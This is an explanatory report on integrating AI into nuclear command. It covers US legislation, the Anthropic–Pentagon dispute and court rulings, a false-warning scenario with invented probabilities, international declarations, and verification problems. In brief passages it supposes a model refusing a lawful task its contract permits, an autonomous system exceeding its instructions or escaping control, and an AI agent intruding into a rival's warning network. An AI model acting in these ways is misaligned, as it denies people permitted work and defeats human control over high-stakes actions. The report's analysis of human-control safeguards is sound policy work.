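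The Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would write the review into law. Liang reports that the draft would also require a way for operators to intervene, a fallback to manual control, records of how a system selected its targets, and the collection of data on failures and near misses. That data might be the most useful part, since so little is known about how military AI fails. But the Pentagon office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

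The draft's ban on AI launch decisions dates back at least to April 2023, when a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. According to AIP's bill tracker, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the bill would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", and it had 25 House co-sponsors, five of them Republicans. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023, and ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after that. Both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

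The idea now depends on the defence act. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. If the present Congress doesn't finish the act by early January, the next one will have to start again. The new Congress might go further, because Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand has already introduced a separate bill against using AI to choose nuclear targets.

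A ban on AI launch decisions would still leave a president free to launch on an AI's false warning, and Congress has limited means of enforcing it. War on the Rocks points out that if an administration disobeys a defence law, Congress has to respond by withholding money, by holding inquiries or, as a last resort, by impeachment. These all take far longer than a launch.

### When the supplier sets conditions

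Companies build the most capable models, so they can also refuse to sell them for certain uses. The roundtable's participants thought AI companies should rule out any role for their models in nuclear launch authority. A later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was not mainly about nuclear weapons, showed what can happen to a company that insists on conditions.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under terms written for government. Six months later it asked for the model to be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises Anthropic's court filing. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude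 Supply Label* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept, but Amodei refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic's case on weapons was about reliability. In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *I Never Would’ve Guessed the Skynet Problem Would Come*, Amodei wrote that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. A developer usually knows its model's faults better than the buyer, so its refusal is useful evidence even if the buyer resents it.

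The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how the military uses AI, rather than the company that makes it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote that the department would always follow the law but would not bend to the "whims of any one for-profit tech company". Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they have no say in a company's terms of service. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it will do a lawful task when asked, and restrictions built into its training make that less certain.

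An official told The Washington Post that during the talks the Pentagon had asked whether it could use Claude to help defend the country against a nuclear missile, and that Amodei had in effect replied that it could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denies this account. If it is accurate, the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because nobody can negotiate with a supplier while a missile is in flight. But the lack of time is also a reason not to depend on a model that might refuse even when its contract permits the use, since changing the contract does not by itself change what the model has learned to do.

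The phrase "all lawful uses" also offers less protection than it seems to, because no statute flatly forbids an AI from ordering a launch. If Congress passed the Senate's ban, that use would become unlawful, and a contract for all lawful uses would exclude it. Elected officials would then have set the limit, which should satisfy the Pentagon's stated objection on this point.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

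Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate the technology. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

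The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

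Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, but the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits Anthropic says it kept. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

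A supplier's refusal can keep its model out of a particular use, but the Pentagon can still buy from a competitor that accepts its terms, and the September ruling gives competitors a reason to accept them. A company that refused only to let its model order a nuclear launch would run less risk, because the government says it wants that limit too.

### One false warning, from the satellite to the president

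A hypothetical state with silo missiles and submarines has adopted the engineering and procedural safeguards. During a crisis, a new version of the model that interprets its infrared satellite data mistakes sunlight on high clouds for twelve missile launches. A fail-safe review months earlier might have revealed that nobody had tested the update on unfamiliar conditions, but the last review predated the update. The laws and contracts don't help either, because this model only reports what it detects.

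The model has no connection to the weapons, so its warning does not set any of them in motion. Two officers have three minutes to assess the warning. One sees the model's conclusion, and the other sees only the infrared images, in which the bright spots stay still instead of climbing as missiles would. The second officer objects, and they report the attack as unconfirmed. The error is most likely to be caught during this assessment.

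If the second officer misses the error, the next check is the radars, which use separate software. A radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, which takes ten minutes in this example, so an empty screen in the third minute doesn't show whether the attack is real. On Blair's worst-case timetable, a president who wanted to launch before impact would have to decide after nine and a half minutes, just before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. A president who had planned to wait would soon learn that the radars showed no missiles. If the radars also failed, that president would still learn that the alarm was false when no warheads arrived.

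Some invented figures show how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose the model makes such an error once in ten years, the officers miss one in ten of these errors, and the radars wrongly confirm one attack in a thousand. Suppose also that a president who plans to wait abandons the plan in one confirmed attack out of a hundred. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

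or one in ten million. The table changes one safeguard at a time.

| Change | What it does to the figures | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in 10 million |
| Both officers see only the model's conclusion | They miss five errors in ten | 1 in 2 million |
| The same model also reads the radar data | The radars always confirm the false attack | 1 in 10,000 |
| The president plans to launch before impact | The radars report too late, and the president launches on one unconfirmed warning in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |

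The last two rows could change places if the figures were different. But haste does harm in two ways whatever the figures, because it removes both the radar check and the time to think. Even the full set of safeguards only just meets Saltini and Pan's example for this one kind of error, leaving no room for other kinds.

The same safeguards would slow the response to a real attack, and a president who waited might be killed. A state that plans to wait therefore has to protect its chain of command as carefully as its weapons.

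## International rules for military AI and how compliance could be checked

A software error in one state's nuclear command system could start a nuclear war even if its rivals protect their own systems carefully, so each nuclear state has an interest in how the others use AI. No treaty limits that use. Governments have issued joint statements and voted on a UN resolution, but none of these is legally binding, and governments have not agreed on any way to check whether a state keeps its commitments.

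### Joint statements and a UN vote

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other governments to endorse it. More than 50 had done so by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. States that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its working life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022. The final version, from November 2023, omits that sentence, so a state can endorse the declaration without promising anything specific about nuclear command.

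The sentence appeared again in September 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, including the United States and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

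In a one-sentence statement on nuclear AI in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that the Chinese government repeated the point in its own summary of the meeting, so neither side can easily claim that the other made it up. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. The November statement does not define its terms.

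In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Its supporters called on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. More than 110 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

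The American vote looks odd because the United States had already promised human control of every critical action. The United States probably objected to the resolution's scope. The resolution treats AI anywhere in the command system as a possible danger, while Congress and American commanders want AI in early warning and planning. If the United States had voted yes, critics could have quoted the resolution against those projects. Nuclear-armed states also tend to resist letting a majority of states without nuclear weapons write rules for their arsenals.

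### The failed conference, Shenzhen and Geneva

The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The American and Russian statements on human control were part of their national reports to the conference, so they still stand, but only as unilateral promises. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February.

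United Nations votes have not filled the gap. In October, a General Assembly committee passed a Japanese resolution urging the nuclear-weapon states to fulfil their duty to negotiate disarmament. It received 150 votes, but China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports before the summit had mentioned a joint text on AI and nuclear weapons, but the leaders' declaration does not mention AI. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date. Putin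 acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue might still cover AI, and would then include Russia, which was not a party to the statement by Biden and Xi.

The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. He told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than the 2024 sentence, since most major operations are not nuclear. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who only types in a start command is still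 involved. Bessent also spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which, read literally, leaves the decisions to the software. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI.

The evidence for this understanding is also weaker than for the one from 2024, because the news reports rest on Bessent's account. However, American diplomats told a conference in Geneva that week that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

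That Geneva conference, which ended on 21 November, tried to launch negotiations on autonomous weapons. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

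Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 were less critical of the United States, which they said had looked for a compromise while Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith. A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says a binding treaty is still possible, according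 to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Even a binding agreement under this convention would probably not apply to a missile-warning centre, because the convention covers conventional weapons. But the negotiators might have to define human control, and nuclear states could use that definition.

Campaigners who have given up on consensus want willing states to write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could restrain many armies that buy autonomous drones, but it would do little for nuclear command, where only the nine nuclear-armed states matter. Those nine took no part in negotiating the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none has joined it. India restated in October that it has no obligations under that treaty, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and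 Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The participants in the Rome Declaration want a treaty on AI in nuclear command, which would have the same problem unless nuclear-armed states signed it.

| Joint text | Who accepted it | What it covers in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, final version, November 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States | Nothing specific |
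| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | More than 110 states, but not the United States or Russia | Command systems that use AI |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | United States, China and Russia | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no mention of AI |
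| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Major military operations of any kind |

### Keeping AI agents out of a rival's command network

An AI agent could cause a nuclear crisis without being part of any nuclear system. If it broke into a rival's warning network, the rival might think the intrusion was the start of a first strike and have minutes to decide how to respond. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for this problem in September 2026. Both take part in a long-running US-China dialogue on AI and security. Reuters summarised their work in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times.

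Sisson wants only humans to be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its most important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise they could use the same words for very different levels of autonomy. A useful definition would have to state how much time and independent information the person must have, but armed forces would probably regard those details as secret.

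As reported, both authors would forbid an AI to start a cyberattack by itself, but a general could still order one. If a victim found hostile code in its warning network, the rule would not help establish whether a human had sent it. Banning all cyberattacks on nuclear command would be simpler, because any intrusion would then break the rule. But intelligence services want to spy on these networks, and spying looks much like preparing an attack. The United States would also have to give up using cyber sabotage to stop missiles before launch.

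Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Trump and Xi agreed on something similar when they met in September. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent later described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, part of a new dialogue in which the two governments will also share methods of testing models. It is not clear whether the channel will include the armed forces.

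A hotline helps only if the other side answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. That is too slow for an incident that unfolds in minutes. A junior officer with permission to pass on only technical facts might be able to answer sooner.

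The caller also has to be believable. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its warning network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If 95% of governments whose AI had misbehaved would call to say so, but 80% of attackers would make the same call to gain time, the call raises the chance of an accident only from 50% to 54%. If the caller also hands over the details needed to find and remove the intruder, which only 5% of attackers would do, the chance of an accident rises to 95%, assuming that 95% of governments whose AI had misbehaved would still call and share those details. The percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that the two governments should agree in advance on what technical information a caller will provide.

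### Why inspectors cannot count software

New START let the United States and Russia make up to 18 inspections a year at each other's bases. Each side declared how many missiles and warheads it had and where they were. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. Suppose a state had cheated at one declared site in ten, and an inspector who visited such a site always noticed. The chance that 18 random inspections would find at least one violation is

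1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Inspectors could not do this with software. Unlike a missile, which comes out of a large factory and can be in only one place at a time, a program can be in a thousand places, and its owner can delete it before an inspection and restore it afterward. The computers that run it look the same whether they are scheduling repairs or ranking nuclear targets. If an inspector at a site with a violation noticed it only 5% of the time, the same 18 inspections would have about a 9% chance of finding one.

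Letting inspectors read the code would be of limited help. They could not work out how a large trained model would behave in a war by looking at its billions of numbers. They might also learn how to fool it, and no government would knowingly give a rival that chance.

Cryptography can partly get around this secrecy. A calculation called a hash turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing the file almost certainly changes the string. A state could give its rival the hash of its warning software without revealing the software. Inspectors could later run the same calculation on the file to check whether anyone had altered it. But they could not tell from the hash what the program did, or whether other computers ran a different one.

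### What outsiders could check instead

Many important promises concern people, buildings and cables, which are easier to observe than code. The table lists four things a state could offer to show.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | How a state could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Crews carry out every launch order by hand | Observers watch a launch drill | Use a different procedure in wartime |
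| Staff practise with the AI switched off | Observers attend, or intelligence agencies time the radio traffic | Rely on the AI again the next day |
| No AI system can send data to the launch network | Inspectors trace the cables at an agreed site | Add a connection later, or at another site |
| The armed forces use AI only for declared purposes | Analysts compare the declaration with budgets, contracts and leaks | Keep a project secret |

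Observing drills and exercises is the easiest check to arrange, and rivals already watch many of them. People running a command system take minutes to respond, change shifts and make mistakes in their messages. A system that consistently answered within two seconds would raise suspicion that AI was running it, although engineers could add a delay to hide this. A drill can show that people know how to do the work, but not whether they would be allowed to do it in a war.

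Physical separation would be the most valuable thing to verify, and an inspector could check it without understanding the model. A one-way link is simple enough for an engineer to examine. But the inspector would have to enter some of the places that states guard most closely. Two rivals might begin by letting each other's engineers examine a full-size copy of a command post, which would at least teach them what to look for.

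Declarations make lying riskier, even though they prove nothing when a state makes them. If a government has listed its uses of AI in nuclear command, a leaked contract for an unlisted use is evidence that it broke its promise. At present such a leak would not show this, because no government has published a list of the "critical" actions it reserves for humans. Perry World House adds that much military AI comes from the commercial sector, where standards and testing methods are already partly public. Two governments could agree to use a published test and exchange a summary of the results without describing a secret programme.

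Some experts worry that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Perry World House argues that the speed of military adoption matters more, and that it is slow enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for new command posts than for software inside existing ones. The Pentagon took years to build its current warning network, but a supplier needs only a night to replace the model that reads its data.

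### What an unverified promise is worth

Sceptics say that a promise nobody can check is worthless, because honest states would behave well without it and dishonest ones will ignore it. An agreement that Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made in January 1994 gives them some support. The two presidents agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. This was in effect a promise about software, since the crews only had to change the targets stored in the missiles' computers. Neither side could check the change, and either could reverse it within minutes. Eight months after the deadline, Yeltsin's aides brought him the nuclear briefcase because of a Norwegian research rocket, and the agreement seems to have done nothing to calm them.

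The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons also has no inspections. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 because it concluded that it did not need them, and it did not restart its programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Without inspections, therefore, only the state that saw no advantage in breaking the ban kept to it.

Most governments would have little reason to break a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A leader who secretly gave a machine that power would risk a false launch without deterring anyone. China's leaders, who insist on tight central command, have a particular reason to keep the decision for themselves. The promise would be least reliable from a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can order a launch. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and it might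 persuade a small nuclear state today to go further.

States have more to gain from cheating on rules for AI that informs the decision. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to let software replace some human checks on missile warnings so that they can launch their silo missiles sooner. If both keep the checks, each gets 3 points. If both drop them, each gets 2, because a mistaken launch is more likely. If only one drops them, it gets 4 for its faster response and the other gets 1. Each side does better by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

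Verification could change this. Suppose that a state which secretly drops its checks is caught with probability d, and that the other side then drops its own. On average the cheat gets

4 × (1 − d) + 2 × d = 4 − 2d,

which is less than the 3 points for honesty only if d is above 50%. With the figures used earlier, inspecting missiles would easily be good enough and inspecting software would not. The scores are invented, and a government that thought a mistaken launch much more likely would keep its human checks without any inspections. Persuading rivals of that danger, for example by sharing results from tests with planted errors, might therefore do as much good as an inspection.

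An unverified promise can also restrain the government that makes it. An American official who wanted to remove the crews from the launch process would have to explain why the United States was breaking its word to China, and opponents in Congress could cite the promise to oppose funding for the change. The restraint is weaker in a state where nobody can question the leader. The promise also creates a danger if the other side believes it and stops preparing for the rival's mistakes.

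States that cannot check each other's software can still agree to limit the harm it could do. Every year since 1998, India has proposed a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. If a state did this by storing its warheads apart from its missiles, inspectors could confirm it by looking at the missiles, which they already know how to do.
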